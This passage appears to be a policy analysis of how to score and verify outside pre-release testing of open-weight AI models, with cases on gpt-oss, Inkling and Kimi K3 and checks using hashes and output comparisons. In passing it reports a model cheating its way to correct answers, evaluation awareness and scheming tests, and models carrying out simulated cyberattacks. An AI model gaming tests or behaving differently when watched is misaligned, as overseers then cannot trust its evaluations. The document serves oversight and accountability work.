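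OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It told METR that a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, nor did it consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that might heavily retrain the model and publish the result.

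METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine. The difference is probably a recommendation to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as carried out, but METR considers it only partly addressed because OpenAI has not published which expert scores a model would have to exceed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set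 them.

This was arguably the most important of the 17. If nobody outside the developer has seen a threshold, they can't tell whether a result would have stopped the release, so the threshold does not count as a condition set beforehand. Keeping it private also makes the disputed tests more important. METR noted that o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged close to the High level, already beat the experts on three of four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. If this test alone kept a model below the threshold, a flaw in it could change the decision.

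In response to METR's concern about ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated models' performance, and ran all the models again. It also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 laboratory procedures, unavailable online, that experts had written and used in their own work. Gpt-oss scored below the expert level on both tests, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

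OpenAI reported that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they marked as highly urgent. It said it had acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, the other two reviewers would have made only five, yet six highly urgent ones would remain. OpenAI may have split, merged or relabelled some, and a public list naming the reviewer behind each recommendation would have resolved the discrepancy.

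OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the three remaining urgent items. One reviewer wanted it to apply a more thorough testing method to every evaluation, and OpenAI replied that it had already tried the method on some and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. The second proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it gave a unique signal. The third was to measure how far open models could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, and OpenAI objected that closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions it used. The replies are brief, but they give readers reasoning they can dispute, which most developers don't provide.

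SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested gpt-oss on biology tasks, including a version that OpenAI had adversarially fine-tuned, and had people probe the model by hand. The fine-tuned model generally scored above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that had not been fine-tuned for the comparison, and below o3 in reliability and depth. While OpenAI was still working on the release, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI ran its own comparison of these models with gpt-oss and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The new releases had reduced gpt-oss's marginal risk without any change to the model.

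Özcan and colleagues are right that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision, since the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, but outsiders did influence the evidence. On the four tests, gpt-oss earns half a point for depth because SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had altered. It earns nothing for time because neither METR nor OpenAI reports how many days SecureBio had. METR's published account earns half a point for independence. OpenAI's response to the reviewers earns half a point for consequence, but not the full point because OpenAI kept its thresholds private. The total is 1.5 out of four, and it might have been higher if METR or OpenAI had reported how long SecureBio had access.

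### Inkling's four testers

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Thinking Machines names four outside organisations that had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse, meaning ways to make the model break the company's rules for its behaviour.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
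- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under evaluation.

This is a better range of subjects than gpt-oss had, and naming the testers lets anyone ask them what they did. But Thinking Machines does not say how long the testers had access or whether any of them could use a version without refusals, fine-tune the model or examine the weights. The company did the adversarial fine-tuning itself. It reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help on weapons or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

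The results are similarly thin. Thinking Machines reports in one sentence that all four testers found no meaningful added risk or, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards compared with existing open-weight models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions external testing without naming the testers or giving dates. The card's safety table has three rows of scores, all for the ordinary version. On one set of adversarial harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, against 71.3% for GLM-5.2 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are useful to a company building a chatbot on Inkling, but they have little bearing on what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. For the altered versions, Thinking Machines gives only its conclusion. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

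None of the four testers appears to have published its own report on Inkling, though a rater should ask them to confirm this. Apollo Research would be the easiest to check, because its *Scheming research* is a public list of its assessments that summarizes what it tested and found for each model. The entry for Meta's Muse Spark, for example, reports that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen.

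Willison noted on 16 July that Thinking Machines was still testing Inkling-Small and had promised the weights "once that work is complete", without giving a date. It is unclear whether all four outside testers tested this smaller model, because Thinking Machines describes their early access as access to Inkling but summarises their findings for both models.

Inkling-Small may be more useful to an attacker than the larger Inkling. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on a single high-end Nvidia B300 chip, while the compressed Inkling needs at least four. Inkling-Small also scored slightly higher on several coding tests, including 80.2% against 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Outside testing of the larger model does not automatically cover a smaller one that performs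 as well and costs less to run.

On the evidence published so far, Inkling earns nothing on three of the four tests and half a point for consequence, because the company reported a result. This does not mean that the testing was poor, since FAR.AI may have had the full weights for a month. The company could raise the total considerably by publishing a page that lists what each tester received and when, and by letting the testers publish. The score would not count in a scorecard that credits only leading models, because GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models already beat Inkling on most of the coding tests in its model card.

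### Who chooses the testers

In both cases the developer picked the testers, which could lead to accusations of favouritism. A developer may choose people who are likely to be lenient, or it may give its friends a commercial advantage, since a security company that gets a new model weeks early can improve its products before its competitors do.

Some evidence counts against the first version. METR criticised OpenAI's unpublished thresholds in an account that OpenAI had the right to approve, and Apollo declined to vouch for Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio's published report on two pre-release checkpoints describes their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning as a critical biosecurity concern. But these are only the cases that became public, and outsiders can't count the testers whom developers never invited back or who softened their wording to avoid that.

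Developers can control what outside testers publish. METR reviewed gpt-oss under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a passage comparing the published study with an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore cannot learn how the text on thresholds changed after METR's criticism. METR also reports that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

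According to Lucas Sato of METR, the organisation's public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He considers developer review reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight. That is a fair defence of METR, but it also means a rater should not treat the post as formal oversight. Developer approval would be easier to accept if it covered only trade secrets and dangerous details, and if the tester could say publicly when it disagreed with a cut.

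The pool of testers is also small. METR, Apollo, SecureBio and FAR.AI did much of the outside testing described here, often for the same few companies. People may notice if a developer drops one of them, which gives the testers some protection. But a tester that depends on early access to a few companies' models has a lot to lose by offending any of those companies. Some testers have even closer ties to the developer. Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 before release, and miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party.

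In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford proposed that a review board, rather than the developer, choose a model's early users. Such a board could also keep a list of qualified testing organisations and assign several to each model, perhaps by lot. Suppose 12 organisations qualify and four of them are lenient. A developer free to choose three could pick only lenient ones, but if a board drew three at random, the chance of that would be about 1.8%. The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them much as long as most of the testers are careful.

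Someone has to pay for a board, and if the developers do, they may gain influence over its members. Few organisations can safely test whether a model helps with making biological weapons, so a random draw could send the most sensitive work to people who lack the skill or security for it. A board would also need time to choose testers, which is awkward for a company whose lead may last six weeks. Secrecy is less of a worry than usual with open-weight models, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway.

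An open call for testers would provide some of the benefits of a neutral board at less cost. The developer would publish the subjects it wanted tested and the qualifications it required, then name the organisations it accepted and give a reason for each refusal. A government institute could also choose the testers or do the testing, though some developers cannot get one to take part. Until a neutral board exists, a developer that uses an open call and lets its testers publish without approval should get the full independence point. A rater could ask the rejected organisations whether the developer's stated reasons were true.

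## Government testing that not every developer can get

Unlike a tester the developer picks, a government institute does not depend on that developer for its next contract. It may also have access to classified knowledge about weapons. But a developer cannot simply order a test. Whether an institute examines a model before release depends on the developer's country, the institute's budget and, in the United States since August 2026, whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

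### Who can get a test before release

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, which would earn half a point on the depth test for outside access. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

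All five companies sell access to closed models, though OpenAI and xAI have also published weights. The agreements do not appear to exclude open-weight models, so OpenAI could presumably offer CAISI a successor to gpt-oss. Thinking Machines has no such standing agreement.

The White House created a second route in early June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government test their most capable models for cyber risks before release. The order also provided for the use of classified benchmarks in deciding which models qualify, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts the access period at up to 30 days before release. Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that granted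 the whole period would just reach the 20 working days needed for a full point for time.

Officials privately presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applied to closed-source, state-of-the-art models that posed a national security risk, although officials had not clearly defined "state of the art". Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that the framework left out American open-weight models, and The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it also left out Chinese ones.

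The framework's reliance on developers' cooperation explains why it leaves out Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". His argument does not explain the exemption for American open-weight developers, who could have cooperated. The exemption is backwards for safety, because findings made after the weights are published come too late to act on.

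At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, which were exempt, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier capability. If officials measure the frontier by closed models, most open-weight releases would still be exempt, because they trail the best closed models by months.

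The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and does not appear to have confirmed the extension by early December. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. A small open-weight developer therefore has no reliable way to learn whether its next model would qualify. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs fear the framework will entrench closed models as the "government-approved" choice.

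In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation also ran the tests, companies that sell closed models could influence who tests their open-weight competitors.

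The government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the autumn. By November it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. At least one CAISI assessment still reached the press, that of GLM-5.3, a model announced in mid-August. But a small institute that is under political direction and publishes little provides weaker evidence than one that publishes routinely.

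### What other countries offer

AISI, the British institute, often gets models before launch and builds elaborate tests that few others could match. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed a simulated attack on a company network in just over five hours, without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test.

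Even AISI's access can depend on another government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI but had reversed that request by 11 October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relays a report in the Telegraph. The companies could presumably have refused, but a rater who took points from them for complying would have been penalizing them for US foreign policy.

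AISI examines open-weight models on its own initiative. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. It ran them through third-party hosts, so it needed no help from their developers. Developers of less capable models cannot expect AISI to test theirs.

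Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the European Union were founding members of an international network of government testing bodies, which China did not join. AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice for evaluations. The network is a forum for comparing methods. A rater cannot tell from membership whether a national institute will test a model at a developer's request, and has to ask the institute. In the EU, the Code of Practice directs developers to qualified independent evaluators, who need not be state bodies.

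In China, Z.ai relied on domestic security partners for GLM-5.3. A Chinese developer seeking a test from a foreign institute might soon also face legal trouble. In October 2026 China proposed draft rules that would ban exports of AI-driven malware-generation technology and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the final rules cover model weights, sending CAISI a version without refusals could be risky, but the rules could also restrict an open release.

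### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Two governments therefore tested an open-weight developer's model between its release as a service and the planned release of its weights.

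The institutes first used ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome bugs. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2. Z.ai later published matching figures. The hardest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

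K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, assuming the attempts were independent. Still, one success shows that K3 can complete the attack. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directs it and gives it initial access. They cautioned that their network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and contained a deliberate path for the attacker.

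K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. This was a warning about Moonshot's service, but it matters less for the published weights, whose safeguards would not have lasted anyway. Because K3 complied, the institutes could fairly measure its existing skill even through the ordinary service, whereas they had to test the American models with safeguards switched off. But they did not report any adversarial fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much further an attacker could develop that skill.

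The institutes called their results preliminary. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. They did not describe the setup, but one possible concern is secrecy, since whoever hosts a model can log the questions that testers send. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues more generally for keeping tests private because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

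### Whether Moonshot took part

The institutes mention no help from Moonshot and do not explain how they got access to the model. They most likely used it as paying customers could. They found the safeguards in place, though ineffective, and a cooperating developer would probably have switched them off, as American companies do for CAISI. The hosting setup also limited their testing, which suggests the same thing. Neither fact is conclusive, because a developer can also give testers free use of its ordinary service.

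Politics made close cooperation unlikely. In the same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly copying capabilities from American models, according to The Straits Times. CAISI had also tested Chinese models uninvited, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released in November 2025.

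Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule on 27 July, four days after the assessment, and there is no sign that the findings changed the release. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, it also published a technical report and some of the software for running the model around the same time. Going ahead was not necessarily wrong, since K3 was better at hacking than any model people could already download but well behind the closed ones. Moonshot could have argued that the added risk was tolerable, but it does not seem to have done so in public.

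In October Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyber-related data and exercises from the model's training. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express. The filtered version therefore failed twice as often. Nobody had independently verified the figures, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

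Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the absolute frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish the most dangerous model anyone can download without breaking that promise, as long as some company sells access to a more capable one. Removing training data is still more useful than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of simply switching it back on.

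The July assessment may have contributed to this change, but Moonshot is not reported to have said so. By October the company had other reasons for it, including China's draft export controls and public alarm about AI-powered hacking. A rater should credit the filtering as a separate safety measure, not as a response to the K3 test.

### Credit for an uninvited test

Applied mechanically, the four tests for outside access give K3 one point. It gets nothing for depth because the institutes probably used the ordinary service, nothing for time because they had at most six working days before they published, and nothing for consequence because Moonshot did not set conditions or publish a response. It gets the point for independence because the institutes chose themselves and apparently published without asking Moonshot, which means Moonshot would be credited for something it did not do.

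There is a reasonable case for letting Moonshot keep part of the credit, because its preview made the early test possible. CAISI finished evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 only after both models were out, too late for any finding to hold back the weights. With K3, Moonshot had four days to reconsider and defenders had four days' warning. Credit might encourage other developers to open a preview and announce when they will release the weights, so that testers know their deadline.

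The British policy institute Chatham House makes a related argument in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). It holds that governments should care less about who built a model than about what it can do, and that what matters is the capacity to evaluate models. On that view, a good uninvited test protects the public as much as an invited one with the same access and results.

The case against crediting government testing is stronger. Moonshot would have behaved the same way if no institute had looked at K3. Institutes tend to pick the models that worry them most, so the points would go to the developers of famous and dangerous models, while a small developer that ran the same preview but wasn't picked would get none. The preview also earns separate credit as a staged release, and a test is little use as a check if the developer ignores the result.

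An uninvited test should therefore earn a developer nothing by itself, and Moonshot scores zero out of four. A developer could still earn points for what it does before or after such a test. If it publicly invites qualified institutes to test the preview and publish whatever they find, that is in effect an open call, and it should get the independence point once an institute does so. If it publishes a response to the findings before it releases the weights, it should get half a point for consequence. Moonshot could have earned that half point with a page explaining why the institutes' results did not justify delaying K3.

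The rater should still use the results of government tests elsewhere in the rating. The K3 assessment shows that the model led the open-weight field in cyber capability, so the rater should score its staging. The rater should also check who is testing and why, since governments have their own interests. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but the press release is not a neutral summary of them.

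Developers also should not lose points in this item for bad findings from a test they did not invite, because the penalty would give them a reason to forbid safety testing in their terms of service.

### Scoring a test the developer could not get

A scorecard may have an item for government testing before release. Suppose this item is worth 10 points, the other items total 40, and a developer has no way to get a government test. The rater can score the item zero, leave it out of the total, or accept a private evaluator's test for 6 points. The table compares the results for a careful developer, with 30 of the other 40 points, and a careless one, with 12. All the numbers are illustrative.

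| Treatment | Careful developer | Careless developer | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the item zero | 30/50 = 60% | 12/50 = 24% | Having access to a government institute |
| Leave the item out | 30/40 = 75% | 12/40 = 30% | A good record on everything else |
| Accept a private evaluator, worth 6 points | 36/50 = 72% | 18/50 = 36% | Finding a qualified outside tester |

Scoring zero is defensible if the scorecard is meant to tell buyers how much testing a model has had, since a good excuse does not make an untested model safer. But a scorecard of developers' practice is supposed to measure their choices, and the zero partly reflects nationality and official policy. Under the August framework, an American company could have lost these points simply because it planned to publish the weights.

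Leaving the item out favors developers that score well elsewhere, because it has the same effect as giving them their average score on the missing item. For the careful developer, that is 7.5 points out of 10. That developer would end up with 75% if it did nothing and 72% if it hired a private evaluator and earned 6 points. Leaving the item out gives a developer a higher score whenever its percentage elsewhere is higher than the percentage it could earn on the item. This rule would therefore give the least incentive for private testing to the developers most likely to arrange a good test.

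Accepting a private evaluator preserves the incentive to get tested, since every point the developer earns raises its total above the 60% it would get with a zero. It is the best of the three treatments for rating conduct, provided that the rater doesn't also offer to drop the item. It favours developers that can pay, but much less than a government test favours those with the right nationality.

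The 6 points for private testing should vary with what the evaluator did. A private evaluator can fine-tune an open-weight model as well as a government institute can, and anyone can use a public benchmark such as ExploitBench. Government institutes have a clearer advantage in fields where the important knowledge is classified, such as nuclear weapons. A rater might therefore let a thorough private cyber test earn nearly all 10 points but cap a private test of weapons risks at 6.

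Some private tests draw on government expertise. Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop reports that the models answered about half the questions accurately, and the best model about 67%. Even when the models recognised that a question could be used for harm, they usually answered it. An open-weight developer with no government agreement could ask Scale to run DualChem before it publishes the weights. That would still be a shallow test, because answering questions is only a small part of making a chemical weapon.

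Crediting the use of free tools requires more caution. In December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a suite it built with Microsoft and others to measure and reduce a model's risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. A developer that runs it is testing its own model, so it earns no credit for outside access. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the same classification of risks in its public Safety Index, which tests both harmful and legitimate requests. An index entry from before the weights were released would count as an outside test, but it would earn no credit for depth if it mainly measures how the unaltered model responds to requests.

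Private testing has rarely earned 6 points in practice. Gpt-oss scored 1.5 out of 4 on the outside-access tests, which is 3.75 on a ten-point scale and would bring the careful developer to 67.5%. Inkling scored 0.5, which converts to 1.25 and would bring the same developer to 62.5%. Government testing should be scored on the same four tests instead of automatically earning 10 points. A rater learns less from a three-day CAISI examination whose results are never published than from a private evaluator that spends a month on the model and reports freely.

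A developer that says it had no route to outside testing should be able to show that it tried, ideally with a dated request to an institute and the refusal, or a public call for private testers that drew no suitable reply. A developer that never asked gets zero. Leaving the item unscored after a failed call is fair in principle, but it would raise the careful developer's score to 75%, above that of a developer that found a tester. A fixed award of 4 points would give it 68% and avoid that result. The rater should judge availability on the date of release, because American policy on sharing models with AISI and on testing open-weight models was changing during the same few months.

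## Checking that the steps happened

A rater can easily check a dated request to a government institute and the institute's refusal. Most claims about staging and outside testing are harder to check, because the people who know what happened work for the developer or have signed a contract with it. Before giving credit, a rater needs to assign each claim an evidence grade, which records how well it is proven. The grades below, like the scoring tests, are illustrations, not an existing standard.

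| Grade | What the rater has | How much the claim counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Support from someone other than the developer, or from a public timestamp | In full |
| Stated in checkable detail | Names, dates, files or methods from the developer that an outsider could check, though nobody has yet | Half |
| Merely asserted | The developer's statement, without such detail | Nothing |

The middle grade exists because a developer that names its tester and gives dates risks having the tester contradict a false claim, whereas one that mentions only "extensive external testing" does not.

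### From claim to grade

A rater can check a release in six steps:

1. List each claim separately.
2. Put the events on a dated timeline.
3. Find a second source for each date.
4. Ask the named testers to confirm what they did.
5. Match the checkpoint they tested to the one the developer released.
6. Give each claim its own grade.

One sentence from a developer can contain several claims. "We held the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model" means that the weights stayed private for two weeks, that partners had the model, and that they examined its dangers rather than just using it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

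To check the timeline, the rater can place a release date between the last time an outsider found the weights missing and the first time an outsider found them available. GLM-5.2 is a simple case. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, found that Z.ai created the model's Hugging Face page on 16 June 2026, which matched the company's announcement. CAISI gives the same release date.

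The date for GLM-5.3 is less clear, because noze dates its weights to 25 August and other sources date them to 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT Home supports the later date, reporting on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the release the evening before. Both dates could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files to a private Hugging Face page on 25 August and made it public three days later, since the page would keep its original creation date. This is a guess, but a rater could test it by finding the earliest copy made by an outsider. For example, a compressed version from 26 August would show that the weights were already public by then. Without such a copy, the rater should use the shorter figure of 11 days.

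A second source must have information that did not come from the developer. A same-day news report of an announcement confirms that the developer made it, but not that its contents are true. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* described Z.ai as releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, but also listed the weights as still to come. The article was reporting a plan, which a rater reading it later could easily mistake for a record of what had happened.

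### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upload history and file hashes on a hosting site | When the files went up, and whether the developer replaced them later | The developer can upload privately first, condense the history or delete the page and start again |
| Service launch notice | When a preview began and who could use it | The developer writes it and can edit it |
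| Archived page | What a web page contained on a given day | The archive may have no copy from the day that matters |
| System card | Who tested the model and what the developer says they found | The developer decides what to leave out |
| Evaluator's own report | Dates, access and findings from the people who did the work | The developer may have had to approve the text |
| Government post | That an institute tested the model, and often when | The institute may have tested only after the release |
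| Reply to a rater's questionnaire | Details that the developer never published | Nobody else has checked the answer, and many companies may not reply |

Upload histories are the best public timestamps because the hosting site records them, but the site may display dates imprecisely. GLM-5.3's discussion page on Hugging Face, for example, dates threads only as "2 months ago" or "26 days ago", which becomes less precise as time passes. A rater should save the file list, with its exact dates and hashes, on the day of release. Recording times in one time zone avoids false conflicts between dates, since an evening release in California happens the next day in Beijing.

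System cards often give a date but not what happened after it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the dates when Apollo Research received two checkpoints but not how long it had access. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that it had less time to test than the gap before the launch suggests. METR's published account of its GPT-5 testing is more useful. It gives the date METR received the first checkpoint, 10 July 2025, and the date it shared preliminary results, 1 August, six days before the release.

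Government posts are usually reliable about dates, and the dates often show that the test came too late to count as pre-release access. On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That was about two months after the weights came out. The evaluation is good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the model during the hold.

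Raters can get some facts only through a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, included six questions about external testing before deployment in the company survey for its 2025 index. The index also has an item on giving safety researchers deep access to models, but its entries for DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) record only that their weights are public. Public weights give researchers deep access only after release, so a rater who wants to know about earlier access has to ask when researchers got it.

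The rater should ask the developer for details that someone could disprove, such as the tester's name, the first and last day of access, and the exact version tested, and should allow several weeks for a reply. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but missing a newspaper's deadline is hardly evidence that a developer skipped these steps.

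### Matching the tested files to the published ones

Open weights let anyone check whether an outside tester had the same model file that was later released, which closed models do not allow. Before the release, the tester runs the file through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, so publishing it does not reveal the weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, so anyone can later hash the released file and see whether the codes match.

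The tester hashes every file it receives, then publishes a dated list of the file names, sizes and hashes, or a single hash of that list. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can hash the released files and compare. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file, so a first comparison needs no download. If every hash matches, the tester had the same model that the public got.

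Hashing a model's files takes little time. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, most of which Z.ai stored in one byte each, so its files total roughly 750 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish in under 13 minutes.

The tester has to publish the hash, because a hash published by the developer leaves the rater relying on the developer's word that it belongs to the model the testers saw. A matching hash from the tester proves only that the tester had the files, so the rater still needs the tester's report to learn what the tester did with them.

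Testers who work after a release can identify their files in the same way. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines in 2025 instead of using the company's service. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, used the officially released checkpoint of GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). From that wording, a rater can identify the model Irregular tested and see that the test did not rely on pre-release access.

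Hash matching often fails because the developer trains the model further after the test. The hashes then differ, but they do not show how much the model changed. A few hours of extra refusal training and a month of training on hacking exercises both produce a mismatch. A tester that kept its copy of the weights could subtract them from the released weights to measure the change. If the contract requires the tester to delete the files, it can instead keep a separate hash for each block of parameters, which would at least show which parts of the model changed.

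Format conversion also breaks the match, even when nobody has changed what the model learned. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in a mainly 8-bit format and, on the same day, a 16-bit version. A tester who had received the 16-bit files would find no match in the main download. The developer can solve this by publishing every format it gave testers, along with the conversion script, so that anyone can convert the 16-bit files and check that they produce the 8-bit ones. The reverse check does not work because the 8-bit numbers have lost detail. Splitting the same weights into different files also changes the file hashes, but not the hashes of the parameter blocks.

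In the third situation, the most common one in which hashing is impossible, the tester used the model only through the developer's service and never had any files to hash.

### Comparing outputs when there are no hashes

A tester who used only the service can still save the questions they asked, the settings and the model's answers. After the release, someone can ask the published model the same questions and check whether its answers follow the same pattern. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so individual answers will differ, and the comparison needs many answers and a statistical test.

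Suppose the model succeeded in 60% of 400 attempts at a set of tasks during the preview, and the published weights succeed in 52% of 400. If the model had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. With 50 attempts on each side, it would appear about 42% of the time, so it would be weak evidence of a change. Testing many subjects separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

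Comparing the text of the answers uses more information than comparing success rates. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in 2024 and applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Companies that host models often compress them to save money, so a mismatch does not prove that a developer swapped the checkpoint. If the service reports the probability of each next word, a tester can save those probabilities too and make the comparison with far fewer questions.

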